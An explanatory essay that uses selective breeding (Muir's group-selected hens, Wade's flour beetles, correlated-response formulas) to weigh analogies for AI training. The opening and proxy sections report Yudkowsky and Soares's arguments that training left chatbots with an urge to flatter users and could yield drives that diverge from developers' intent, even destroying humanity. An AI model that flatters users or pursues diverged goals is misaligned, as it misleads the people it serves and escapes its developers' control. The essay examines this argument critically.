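# Unintended results of selective breeding and what they suggest about training AI

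## Selection, side effects and the question about AI training

Selective breeding, or artificial selection, is the practice of choosing which animals or plants reproduce so that a wanted trait becomes stronger or more common in later generations. It works, often very well, but it also tends to cause changes the breeder did not intend. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) remarked in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that selection on one character "almost always leads to changes in others".

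This old observation matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence, because the parties disagree about what AI training resembles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare it with natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, yet humans use contraception, and that training an AI to be helpful may fail in the same way. Yudkowsky had made the point about humans in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He wrote that agents who cared only about leaving genes would not bother with sex that involved birth control, and would give up sweets as soon as eating them hurt their chances of reproducing.

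According to the argument, selection tends to produce mechanisms that are easy to build. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would need a brain that understands winter, hunger and mating. A simple urge to bury nuts requires much less, and that urge is what squirrels have. Similarly, the human taste for sugar served as a proxy for nutrition because sweet food was usually nourishing in ancestral conditions. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) adds that people now make sucralose, which satisfies the taste but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to strengthen whatever inner mechanism scores well, and they expect the resulting drives to diverge from what the developers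 intended once an AI has options it lacked in training. They conclude that a superhuman AI built by current methods would probably destroy humanity as a side effect. That conclusion also depends on how capable and persistent such a system would be, which the squirrel and sugar examples cannot establish.

Critics reply that natural selection is the wrong comparison. Nobody chose what it would favour, whereas developers choose the training text, the tasks and the scores, which is why Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, preferred the analogy of animal breeding. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* adds that trainers can hold their criterion constant, and that an AI should then be much more likely to do what it was selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to natural selection because developers reward behaviour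 without knowing what structures inside the system produce it. For most of history, breeders also selected traits without knowing what inside the animal produced them. If breeding is the better comparison, both its successes, such as obliging dogs, and its side effects, such as lameness in chickens, count as evidence about AI training.

### Natural selection, breeding and training

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of those differences, and that some of the inherited differences affect how many descendants an individual leaves. Traits whose bearers leave more descendants then become more common without anyone choosing them.

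In artificial selection, a person chooses which animals breed. The standard procedure is to measure a trait in every animal, rank the animals, and breed only from the top share. The measure used for ranking is called the selection criterion, and it can differ from the breeder's goal. For example, a shepherd who wants a profitable flock may rank sheep only by fleece weight. Natural selection also continues during artificial selection. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* points out that animals with extreme values of a trait may be less fertile, in which case natural selection works against the breeder within the same generation.

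AI training repeatedly adjusts a single model instead of breeding from selected members of a population. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, contains billions of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the model passages of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, a procedure called gradient descent. After billions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, though the continuation may be rude or false.

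Developers therefore add a stage in which they reinforce preferred behaviour. The model writes answers to many prompts, and these are scored by human raters, by another model that imitates human raters, or by an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Gradient descent then changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score serves as the selection criterion, and the goal is the helpful assistant that the developers have in mind. Breeders and developers both act on what they can observe, but the changes accumulate in a genome or a set of weights that they only partly understand. According to AI Frontiers, engineers can say even less about how weights relate to behaviour than biologists can about how DNA does.

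### How far the selected trait moves

Animal breeding has something the argument about AI mostly lacks, a quantitative theory of what selection will do. Its starting point is the breeder's equation, which the animal breeder Jay Lush popularised in 1937:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. R, the response, is the offspring's average minus that population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that is due to inherited differences and passes predictably to offspring. It ranges from 0 to 1.

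If the chosen parents average 10 units above the population average and the heritability is 0.5, their offspring will average 5 units above it. The other half of the parents' advantage came from good feed, good luck or combinations of genes that break up in the next generation. Exceptional parents therefore tend to have offspring that are good but less exceptional. Geneticists use the term "breeding value" for the part of an animal's advantage that it does pass on. Breeders have difficulty selecting for it because they cannot see it directly.

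A selection differential (S) of 10 units might reflect severe selection in a uniform herd or mild selection in a very variable one. Breeders therefore divide S by the trait's standard deviation, a measure of spread, to get the selection intensity, i. For a trait with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, breeding from the best 25% of animals gives an intensity of 1.27, and breeding from the best 5% gives 2.06.

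The equation is a simplification even for a single trait. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* works through measurements of bristle number in fruit flies, where sons resembled their fathers much less than daughters did. If an experimenter chose fathers with two more bristles than average and mothers with one fewer, daughters would be predicted to have slightly more bristles than before and sons slightly fewer, so each sex would change in the opposite direction to the selection on it.

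### Why other traits move too

The parents a breeder chooses for one trait will usually differ from the herd in other traits too. In an example from Walsh's *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2018), parents chosen for trait X stand 5 units above average on trait Y, whose heritability is 0.3. Trait Y might rise, fall or stay the same in the next generation, depending on whether the breeding values for the two traits are correlated, which can't be determined from the parents' own measurements. It would therefore be wrong to apply the breeder's equation to Y as well and predict a rise of 1.5 units.

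The genetic correlation, r_G, measures how far they do, on a scale from -1 to +1. The change in Y that follows from selecting on X is the correlated response:

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_Y

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the selection intensity on trait X, the one the breeder selects;
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y;
- r_G is the genetic correlation between X and Y;
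- σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y, as measured in the animals.

The formula can be derived using A_X and A_Y, the standard deviations of the breeding values for the two traits. Selecting on X changes X by i × h_X × A_X, which is another form of the breeder's equation. For each unit of change in the breeding value for X, the breeding value for Y changes on average by r_G × A_Y / A_X. Multiplying these two expressions cancels A_X, and replacing A_Y with h_Y × σ_Y gives the formula. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* uses it to predict how selecting for one trait would change others in beef cattle.

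Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let i be 1.4, which corresponds to breeding from roughly the best fifth of the animals. Let h_X be 0.6, h_Y 0.5, r_G -0.4 and σ_Y 10 units. Then

CR = 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (-0.4) × 10 = -1.68

The unselected trait, Y, falls by 1.68 units a generation, about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small enough that a breeder could attribute it to a bad year. If X also has a standard deviation of 10 units, it rises by about 5 units a generation, so the programme looks like a success. Over ten generations at the same rate, Y falls by about 17 units, to a level that only about one in twenty animals fell below at the start.

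In the same invented herd, a breeder who only looked at the animals could miss the problem. The observable correlation between two traits has a genetic part and an environmental part, which may have opposite signs. Well-fed animals, for instance, may do better on both traits even though the genes that favour one harm the other. If the environmental correlation in the example is +0.3, the formula that Walsh gives for combining the two parts puts the observable correlation between X and Y at about +0.09. The breeder would see a very slight positive correlation, select on one trait, and drive the other down. Walsh also notes that observable and genetic correlations often agree in sign and rough size, so this kind of mismatch is possible but not the rule.

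Genetic correlations have two main causes. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. According to *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, the gene's product may act on more than one target, or it may belong to a chemical pathway with more than one effect. The other is linkage disequilibrium, in which separate genes for different traits tend to be inherited together, typically because they lie close to each other on a chromosome and the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations seldom separates them. Migration, chance and mating between similar individuals can also produce such associations.

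The difference matters to a breeder who wants to remove a side effect. Reshuffling breaks up an association between separate genes, slowly if they are close neighbours, but it cannot separate the two effects of a single gene. Even then, the breeder can still change the two traits independently unless their genetic correlation is perfect. Walsh gives an example with a correlation of +1, in which selection pushes one trait up and the other down, and neither changes. With any weaker correlation, some animals carry a better combination than the rest, and a breeder who measures both traits can find them, though progress is slower.

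The figure of 17 units is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that nothing in the formula changes for ten generations. Selection changes how common each gene is, which in turn changes the heritabilities and the genetic correlation. Bohren and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Douglas Falconer selected mice for growth on rich and on poor diets. The genetic correlation between growth on the two diets, calculated from the results, was about the same in both lines for four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65. Over generations 5 to 13 it was 1.25 in one line and -0.02 in the other. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the simple theory no longer fit the results. In some of Bohren and colleagues' own computer models, nine generations of selection on one trait did not change a second trait, although selection on the second trait changed the first. The formula is a fair guide to the next few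 generations but is less reliable over the long run, so breeders have reason to keep measuring.

### Four ways a result can be unintended

Correlated response explains many, but not all, of the surprises in breeding. Selection can produce unwanted results in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Breeders often select on a stand-in because the trait they want to improve is slow or expensive to measure, or shows in only one sex. This can be sensible. In another invented example, suppose the stand-in has an h of 0.7 and a genetic correlation of 0.6 with the goal, while h for the goal itself is only 0.3. By Walsh's formulas, selecting on the stand-in would then improve the goal 40% faster than selecting on it directly at the same intensity. But selection also acts on whatever else raises the stand-in. Yudkowsky and Soares see this in chatbots. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone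 Dies*, they write that training often reinforced flattery and left the models with something like a basic urge to flatter their users. They also describe a separate difficulty, which is that training data do not clearly distinguish doing what is helpful from doing what makes a person say it was helpful. The obvious remedy is to use a better criterion, where one exists.

In other cases, the criterion is exactly what people wanted, but the animals can meet it in a way nobody foresaw. Flour beetles selected for small populations, for example, began eating one another. Counting the beetles more accurately would not have prevented this. Someone has to look at how the result came about and decide whether it is still welcome.

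An unmeasured trait may change along with the selected one, which is the correlated response in the formula. The selected trait improves as expected, but the animal is harmed in some other way. Breeders can remedy this by recording the second trait and giving it some weight when they choose parents.

Finally, later conditions may differ from those during selection. Geneticists use the same mathematics here, treating one trait in two environments as two traits with a genetic correlation between them. Walsh's example is a crop that breeders improve at a regional research station and subsistence farmers then grow on much poorer land. If the correlation between yield at the station and yield on the farm is well below 1, much of the improvement will not carry over to the farm. Machine learning researchers call such a difference in conditions a distribution shift. The argument from contraception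 is mainly about this kind of shift, since the desire for sex led to children fairly reliably until people had contraception. Breeders can guard against the problem by selecting under the conditions of later use, but only to the extent that they know what those conditions will be.

A case can belong under more than one of these headings, and none of them implies that the result surprised anyone. A breeder who knows that r_G is -0.4 can calculate the fall of 1.68 units before mating a single pair, and may go ahead anyway because the gain in the other trait outweighs it. The breeder then foresees and tolerates the fall without intending it. Another breeder may be surprised by the same fall but not mind it. These distinctions affect what a case can be used to prove. If breeders foresaw a side effect and accepted it for the sake of profit, the case is good evidence of their priorities, but weak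 evidence about whether more careful selection could have avoided the side effect.

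## Laying hens: selecting the best individual layers and getting aggressive flocks

A conventional cage on an egg farm typically holds five to nine hens. Each hen has 412 to 438 square centimetres of floor, about two thirds of a sheet of A4 paper, according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014). Breeders who wanted hens that laid more eggs could not tell which hen in such a cage had laid which egg. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, said in the ProSocial World interview *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that they rebuilt their testing houses with one hen to a cage. This gave every hen her own record, which the best statistical methods of the time for estimating breeding values also required.

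Breeders selected hens housed in individual cages, where pecking could not affect the egg count. Hens that live together may pull out each other's feathers, and the pecking sometimes ends in cannibalism. Farms limit the damage by dimming the lights and trimming beaks. Beak trimming concealed much of the mismatch between the conditions in which hens were selected and those in which they were kept. The National Agricultural Library's *Poultry Breeds* describes trimming as the removal of a third to a half of the beak, with signs of both acute and chronic pain afterwards.

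### Muir's group-selected hens

Muir suspected that competition between cage mates was limiting the breeders' progress, partly because he had selected flour beetles for survival on scarce food as a doctoral student and they had become cannibals. He proposed group selection, which in breeding means keeping or rejecting whole groups of animals based on the group's performance. By his account, several people laughed at him, since many biologists regarded group selection as a discredited idea about evolution in nature. He thought the theoretical objections mattered much less in a poultry house, where the breeder decides which birds share a cage and which mate.

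*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the results of an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. Muir housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, with their beaks intact and the lights bright. He selected or rejected each family as a whole, based on how well its hens survived and laid. He also kept an unselected control line in one-bird cages, with about as many breeding birds as the selected line.

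In generation 2, 68% of the hens in the selected line died within the year. By generation 6 only 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among control hens, which had no cage mates to hurt them. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days. Annual egg output per hen, counting the hens that died, rose from 91 to 237.

Most of those extra eggs came from hens living longer. The number of days survived doubled, while the rate of lay rose by about a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days. Survival improved faster than Muir expected, with most of the change complete by the third generation. The selected hens also tolerated heat better than control or commercial hens in shared cages, although Muir had not selected for heat tolerance.

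The control hens lived alone, so the fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8% compares hens in shared cages in different years. Deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*), so better conditions in the later years could have produced some of the improvement. Ruling that out required keeping selected and unselected hens in the same kind of cage at the same time.

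### The commercial strain in shared cages

After seven generations of selection, Muir and James Craig compared three stocks in both single-bird and 12-hen cages: the group-selected line, the control line and a commercial strain. According to Muir and colleagues, all three came from the same source, but the company had kept selecting the commercial strain for productivity in single-bird cages, and the researchers took their new sample of it 20 years after the first.

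In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the controls. In the 12-hen cages, the group-selected hens laid the most. The hens entered these cages at 17 weeks of age with intact beaks, and by 58 weeks the death rates were as follows:

| Stock | Deaths in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|
| Group-selected | 20% |
| Unselected control | 54% |
| Commercial | 89% |

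A breeder who saw only the single-cage records would have chosen the commercial strain.

The group-selected and control hens shared an origin and went through the same test, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable, and it shows that group selection had a large effect. Muir and colleagues also conclude from the gap between the commercial and control hens that individual selection had made the birds do worse in groups. This is plausible but less certain, because it rests on a single commercial strain that could have changed over 20 years through chance or selection on other traits.

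*Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009), an article for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that deaths from aggression and cannibalism rose about tenfold in one commercial line over more than 20 years of selection. The difference was much smaller in the 12-hen comparison, where total deaths were 54% in one stock and 89% in the other.

The 89% death rate comes from hens that Muir tested with whole beaks in full light, so it is not the death rate on a commercial farm. When he first presented the work, the company that had supplied the birds was outraged by these test conditions. The company had a point, because its customers did not keep hens that way. Muir replied that change was needed, and that the company's breeding theory was wrong because it left out the effects of a hen's genes on her cage mates.

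### The popular version

Many people know a different account of this research, told mainly by the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. He included it in his 2007 book *Evolution for Everyone* and, according to *Nobody here but us chickens…* (2007), in a talk. He told it again in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* and in his introduction to the 2016 interview with Muir.

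In Wilson's account, Muir ran two breeding programmes side by side, one using the most productive hen in each cage and the other using all the hens in the most productive cages. After six generations of choosing the best hen, a cage that should have held nine birds held three, which were nearly featherless. The other six were dead. Egg production had plummeted, and Muir had bred what Wilson calls "a nation of psychopaths". Choosing the best cages had meanwhile raised production by 160%.

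The 160% figure is correct, as eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The published designs do not include a line bred from the best hen in each cage. Muir's 1996 experiment had a group-selected line and an unselected control, and Muir and Craig's comparison added the commercial strain, which the company had selected in single-bird cages. According to the National Agricultural Library, researchers at Purdue did breed a line with poor survival, but they used group selection in reverse, choosing families with low group productivity and survival.

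Muir's own remarks in the interview give a reason to doubt the story. Picking the best layer in a shared cage requires knowing which hen laid each egg, and Muir says breeders could not tell. Trap nests, which shut a hen in while she lays, would show this, but none of the accounts mentions them. Muir did not correct Wilson's introduction and said he had expected the results, so an unpublished trial remains possible. A simpler explanation is that people retelling the story replaced the commercial strain with the best hens from each cage. Muir and colleagues' 2014 review has photographs of commercial hens after a year in 12-bird cages, next to a photograph of the group-selected hens, and these would fit Wilson's description.

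The story is still being retold, and its details have changed. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* gives five generations instead of six. In the version in Purdue's alumni magazine, *Purdue Alumnus*, Muir fills one cage with top layers from different cages and another with an average group that had laid well together.

In the shared cages of Wilson's story, a hen that drives others from the feed may lay more than they do, so breeding from the top hen could favour this behaviour directly. The company selected hens in single-bird cages, where a hen gains nothing from a tendency to attack others. If that selection did make the hens more dangerous, it must have done so as a correlated response, through genes that affect both laying and behaviour towards other hens.

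### How the selected birds behaved

Muir named his line the Kinder Gentler Bird, but the behavioural results only partly fit the name. For a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) watched 48 of the 12-hen cages for each stock, along with 48 sets of four single-bird cages. In the 12-hen cages, the group-selected hens showed fewer agonistic acts, such as threats and attacks, than the controls, and the commercial hens showed the most. Young adults of the three stocks behaved alike in single-bird cages.

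Craig and Muir also staged contests between pairs of birds from the selected and control lines. The hens of the two lines did not differ, but the selected males were more aggressive than the control males and tended to dominate them.

This counts against the idea that Muir bred a generally peaceful chicken. His criterion was how hens lived and laid in a family cage. It did not include how males behave or how a hen treats an opponent in a two-bird contest. Selection could therefore have reduced conflict in crowded cages without changing the birds' readiness to fight for rank. Some of the improvement may not involve aggression at all. Ellen and colleagues note that whether a hen dies from cannibalism depends on her own genes as well as those of the bird that pecks her, so Muir may also have selected hens that were less likely to become victims.

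The plant ecologist Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for ‘Goodness’?*, accepted Wilson's account of the two programmes but denied that selecting the best cages had produced cooperation. In his view it had raised the proportion of "crumb-collectors", subordinate hens that tolerate bullying, live on leftover food and lay a modest number of eggs. A few aggressive "strong-pluckers" would remain in each cage and lay the most. Many plant communities are similar, with a few large plants and many small ones that tolerate being deprived of resources.

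The pair contests count against this explanation. A line increasingly made up of subordinates should have lost to the control line, but its hens did about as well as the control hens and its males tended to win. It also seems unlikely that many strong-pluckers remained in cages where hens died no more often than hens living alone. Testing Aarssen's prediction that a few dominant hens lay a disproportionate share of the eggs would require a separate egg record for each hen in a shared cage, which breeders had struggled to get.

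### The theory of social genetic effects

The breeder's equation assumes that an animal's genes affect only its own performance. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, in *Multilevel selection 1*, observe that theory of this kind cannot explain why some traits fail to respond to selection among individuals. The geneticist Bruce Griffing had shown in the 1960s how to include the neighbours. In his model, the performance of hen i in a cage of n hens is

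P_i = A_D,i + E_D,i + Σ(A_S,j + E_S,j)

A_D,i is the direct effect of hen i's genes on her own performance, and E_D,i is the non-heritable part. The sum covers her n − 1 cage mates. A_S,j is the effect of cage mate j's genes on hen i, which geneticists call a social genetic effect, and E_S,j is the non-heritable part of j's influence.

Each hen expresses her direct effect once, in her own record, and her social effect n − 1 times, in the records of the others. Her total breeding value, the whole heritable effect of her genes on the flock, is therefore

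TBV = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

Now suppose a breeder fills cages with unrelated hens and breeds from those with the best individual records. The flock improves only if hens with good records also tend to have high total breeding values. With unrelated cage mates, a hen's record and her total breeding value share only her own direct effect. Their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, is σ²_AD + (n − 1)σ_ADS, and the response is

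R = i × [σ²_AD + (n − 1)σ_ADS] / σ_P

Here, i is the selection intensity, σ_P is the standard deviation of the records, and σ²_AD is the variance of the direct effects. The covariance between direct and social effects, σ_ADS, is negative if hens with good genes for their own performance tend to lower their neighbours' performance.

Let σ²_AD be 1 and σ_ADS be −0.2. The part in square brackets is then

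- 1 + 3 × (−0.2) = +0.4 in cages of 4;
- 1 + 11 × (−0.2) = −1.2 in cages of 12.

With the same birds and the same rule for choosing parents, the flock improves in cages of fewer than six hens and declines in cages of more than six. At six, the bracket is exactly zero. In the cages of 12, a breeder who selected harder would make the flock deteriorate faster.

Despite the decline, the flock has useful genetic variation that breeding from the best individuals fails to use. The variance of the total breeding values is σ²_AD + 2(n − 1)σ_ADS + (n − 1)²σ²_AS. If the variance of the social effects, σ²_AS, is 0.1, this comes to 1 − 4.4 + 12.1 = 8.7 in cages of 12, far more than the direct variance of 1.

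One remedy is to cage sisters together. If r is the relatedness of the cage mates, the bracket becomes r × σ²_TBV + (1 − r) × [σ²_AD + (n − 1)σ_ADS], where σ²_TBV is the variance of the total breeding values. For full sisters r is 0.5, so the bracket in the example is 0.5 × 8.7 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = +3.75. The breeder can still choose the hens with the best individual records, because a hen with genes for injuring her cage mates lives among sisters that carry many of the same genes, which lowers her own record. In this theory, choosing whole families by their average, as Muir did, also guarantees a positive response, but inbreeding rises faster because entire families drop out.

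Muir says that in the first few generations his hens improved by more than the selection differential, as if the heritability were above 1. This is impossible under the ordinary breeder's equation, but social effects may explain it. When hens affect each other's records, each hen influences many records, so the variance of the total breeding values can exceed the variance of the individual records. For body weight in quail, Ellen and colleagues list an ordinary heritability of 0.16 and a total heritable variance equal to 1.35 times the variance of the records.

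Ellen and colleagues think that, for most traits, each animal probably has less influence on each neighbour in a larger group. If that is true of hens, the invented numbers exaggerate the effect of cage size. The covariance between direct and social effects is also not always negative. For survival in crossbred hens, estimates of the genetic correlation ran from −0.83 to −0.37. For purebred hens they ran from −0.31 to 0.18, and none differed significantly from zero. From such estimates, Ellen and colleagues predicted that one generation of individual selection among unrelated cage mates would shorten survival by 8.1 days in crossbreds and lengthen it by 9.7 days in purebreds. In mink the correlation for bite marks was 0.90, so animals that bit more also got bitten more, and choosing the least bitten should reduce biting. Breeders have to estimate the correlation in their own stock before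 they can tell whether individual selection will backfire.

### The quail experiment

Muir eventually made a comparison like the one in Wilson's story, but with Japanese quail and body weight instead of hens and eggs, and published it in *Genetics* in 2005. According to Ellen and colleagues, he kept the birds in groups of 16, weighed them at 43 days, and used two generations to estimate the direct and social effects. He then chose the parents of one line by their total breeding value and those of the other by their direct breeding value alone.

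After six generations, the quail chosen by total breeding value were significantly heavier, and slightly fewer of them died. Those chosen on direct effects alone were a little lighter than at the start, and more of them died. The fall in weight was not statistically significant, so it is safe to conclude only that selection failed to make them heavier. This failure is much less dramatic than the one in the story, but the experiment actually compared selection with and without the social effects.

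In a later experiment, reported in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) applied the same selection procedure to quail that lived with relatives and to quail in randomly assembled groups. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per "mini-generation" (a fifth of a generation) among relatives and by 0.13 grams in the random groups. Mortality was 6.6% among relatives and 8.5% in the random groups. The rates of improvement did not differ significantly from what the theory predicted.

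Caging relatives together also avoids the need for accurate estimates of both kinds of effect and of the correlation between them, which selection on total breeding value requires. In the earlier quail work, such selection improved the birds by less than the theory predicted, and Muir and colleagues think errors in those estimates were the most likely reason.

### Breeding against pecking for cage-free housing

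The European Union banned conventional cages from 2012 but still allowed cage-free systems and furnished cages, which have perches and nests. A hen on an open floor can dust-bathe, forage and flap her wings, but she also lives in a large flock with an unstable pecking order and a higher risk of feather pecking and cannibalism. Muir describes aggressive hens in floor pens as "a blood bath". He thinks that housing with places to hide would help, at considerable cost, and that breeding should solve the rest of the problem.

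One way to reduce feather pecking is to watch hens and breed from those that peck least. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which feather pecking fell significantly after three generations of this selection, but watching thousands of hens takes too long for a commercial company. The method also doesn't account for inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be pecked.

*Comparison of Empirical and Theoretical Responses to Selection Against Mortality* (Ellen, Visscher and Bijma, 2014) describes a trial of a cheaper method within a commercial breeding programme. The breeding birds stayed in single cages, where the company could record their eggs, while relatives with intact beaks lived in small family groups. The researchers chose which birds to breed by how long their relatives survived. The selected hens lived 13 days longer than unselected controls in generation 1, 12 days less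 in generation 5 and 19 days longer in generation 6.

These results are small compared with Muir's gain of 179 days, and they vary so much that a single comparison with the controls means little. The expected gains in theory were only 1.3 to 5.0 days a generation, because the company had to mate its birds before most of the survival records were in. The results were steadier against a line selected for poor survival, which the hens selected for long survival outlived by 26 to 29 days in the three generations that had both lines. In other tests, the hens selected for long survival were less fearful than unselected hens and had fewer comb and toe injuries, so the method seems to work, though slowly.

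Breeding companies now test hens in several kinds of housing. According to WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, they place groups of each sire's offspring on different farms because only some families perform similarly everywhere. Survival responds best to this selection, followed by egg production and then temperament. The programme in *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* still records laying in single cages, but also records it in group cages and under practical conditions, and scores mortality and feathering in the group cages. Predicting breeding values from DNA could speed up selection, since pecking and mortality are expensive to record.

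Muir said in 2016 that most poultry breeders were using some form of selection that took the group into account. One egg company had been doing so without knowing it. It had copied maize breeders, who judge plants by the row, by comparing families of hens housed in groups. Muir credits the company's growth largely to the resulting improvement in survival, but he is not a neutral judge, and other factors may also have contributed.

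He also recalled that the breeding company Newsham Hybrids used group selection on pigs and quickly got animals that lived together much better. New owners then discarded the lines, he said, calling the pigs "a bunch of pacifists" because ordinary pigs beat them up when the two were mixed. Farms often mix pigs of different breeds, so the owners preferred aggressive ones.

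## Flour beetles: selecting for small populations and getting cannibalism

When Muir proposed group selection for hens, many biologists associated the idea with a theory that animals limit their own numbers. Before the mid-1960s, according to *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, explanations of social behaviour often appealed to the "good of the group". One example was the idea that a species reproduces less ahead of a shortage.

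The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards made the best-known case for this view in 1962. As Sinervo (1997) explains in *Levels of Selection*, the argument is that a population that breeds without limit strips its food supply and dies out, while one whose members hold back survives. If offspring inherit this restraint, populations of restrained breeders should gradually replace the others. Critics replied that an animal that ignored the restraint would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its descendants would soon take over the group. Individuals also reproduce much faster than populations die out, so unrestrained breeders would usually prevail long before extinction could eliminate them.

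Group selection can still favour restraint under some conditions. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the requirement as

C/B < F_ST

C is the number of offspring an animal loses through restraint, and B is the number that others gain in total. F_ST measures how closely related the animal is, on average, to the neighbours that share the benefit. If the animal loses one offspring and its neighbours gain four in total, C/B is 0.25, so the neighbours must on average be more closely related to it than half-siblings would be.

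Yudkowsky also cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism reduced an animal's reproductive success by 3% and a group of pure altruists did twice as well as a group with none. Altruists and selfish animals both persisted. With groups of 50, or with a reduction of 6%, only the selfish animals remained. Such narrow conditions may be rare in nature, but an experimenter can make group selection as strong as necessary by deciding which populations reproduce.

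### Wade's experiment

The evolutionary biologist Michael Wade did this in an experiment published in 1976. He used the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, a pest whose eggs, larvae, pupae and adults all live together in flour. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each laboratory population. In one treatment he founded the next populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. He did not choose among the beetles within a population. In the control treatment he did not select among populations either, which left natural selection to act on the beetles within each one.

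The selected populations responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20 (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014, *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*). Without group selection, mean size fell from over 200 adults to about 50 over the same period.

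Selection for large populations prevented most of a steep decline. Without the controls it would look like a failure, because 178 adults is fewer than the control populations had at the start. The controls also show that numbers would have fallen by about three quarters anyway, so selection for small populations accounts only for the further fall from about 50 to 20.

The controls probably shrank because of natural selection within them. Goldsby and colleagues point out that cannibalism gives a beetle an advantage over the rest of its group, although a group of cannibals is likely to be small. A beetle that eats eggs gets a meal and removes some of its own offspring's competitors. Ellen and colleagues cite Wade's work as a case in which individual selection for larger populations made them smaller, which fits the theory of social genetic effects. That description is a little imprecise, because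 nobody selected individual beetles in the controls. Inbreeding may also have reduced the control populations.

### Several ways to have few adults

Red flour beetles are cannibals even without selective breeding, though people who retell the experiment usually say that the beetles selected for small populations became cannibals. Flinn and Campbell (2012) describe cannibalism as a very important influence on the species' numbers. In their tests, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven and adult males two.

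Strains can also have inherited differences in cannibalism, so selection could act on it. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied high- and low-cannibalism strains of a related species, the confused flour beetle. The strains had stayed distinct for over two decades without selection to keep them apart.

Wade measured his beetles' fecundity (how many eggs they laid), development time, body weight and cannibalism, among other traits. The populations selected for large population size did better than the controls on every measured trait that should help a population grow, except the rate at which larvae ate eggs.

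Judging by their averages, the populations selected for small size should not have been small. On average they equalled or beat the controls on all of these components, and their adults ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control adults did.

Wade found the explanation when he looked at each population separately. The small populations differed significantly from one another in five of nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that the populations had responded differently because a population can be small for many reasons. Apparently a single weakness could keep a population small, and averaging hid these weaknesses because they varied between populations.

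Slow development could also lower a population's count, because Wade counted only adults. Beetles that were still larvae or pupae on day 37 did not add to the total.

The usual summaries of Wade's experiment are true of some populations in the small-population treatment but not of the treatment as a whole. Goldsby and colleagues write that cannibalism rates were higher when Wade selected for small populations, and ScienceBlog reports that egg cannibalism evolved in that treatment.

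### Yudkowsky's use of the case

In Yudkowsky's version, Wade selected for small populations, and the adult beetles "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restraining their breeding. Yudkowsky calls this "massively obvious in retrospect" and asks why the early group selectionists had expected a much nicer outcome.

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists expected restraint because they would have liked to see it. They began with the appealing idea that foxes breed only as fast as the supply of rabbits allows. Then they looked for a reason why nature would work that way, and settled on group selection. Once they had a mechanism that seemed to give the answer they wanted, they did not ask what else it might produce. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone neutrally predicting the effect of selection for small populations would have thought of eating other animals' young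 long before restraint.

Theory gives good reason to agree. An animal that limits its own breeding leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours, so natural selection within the population works against restraint even while the experimenter selects for it. An animal that eats its neighbours' young does not have this disadvantage. In populations selected for small size, both kinds of selection can favour cannibalism.

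The detail about female larvae appears to be a mistake. Wade's 1976 paper does not report that the cannibals preferred females. The sex ratios it includes do not seem to have varied significantly among the small populations, as they probably would have if some populations had been eating mostly females. The detail may have sounded right because females lay the eggs, so killing them would be an efficient way to shrink a population. The sex difference that Flinn and Campbell found was in which adults did the eating.

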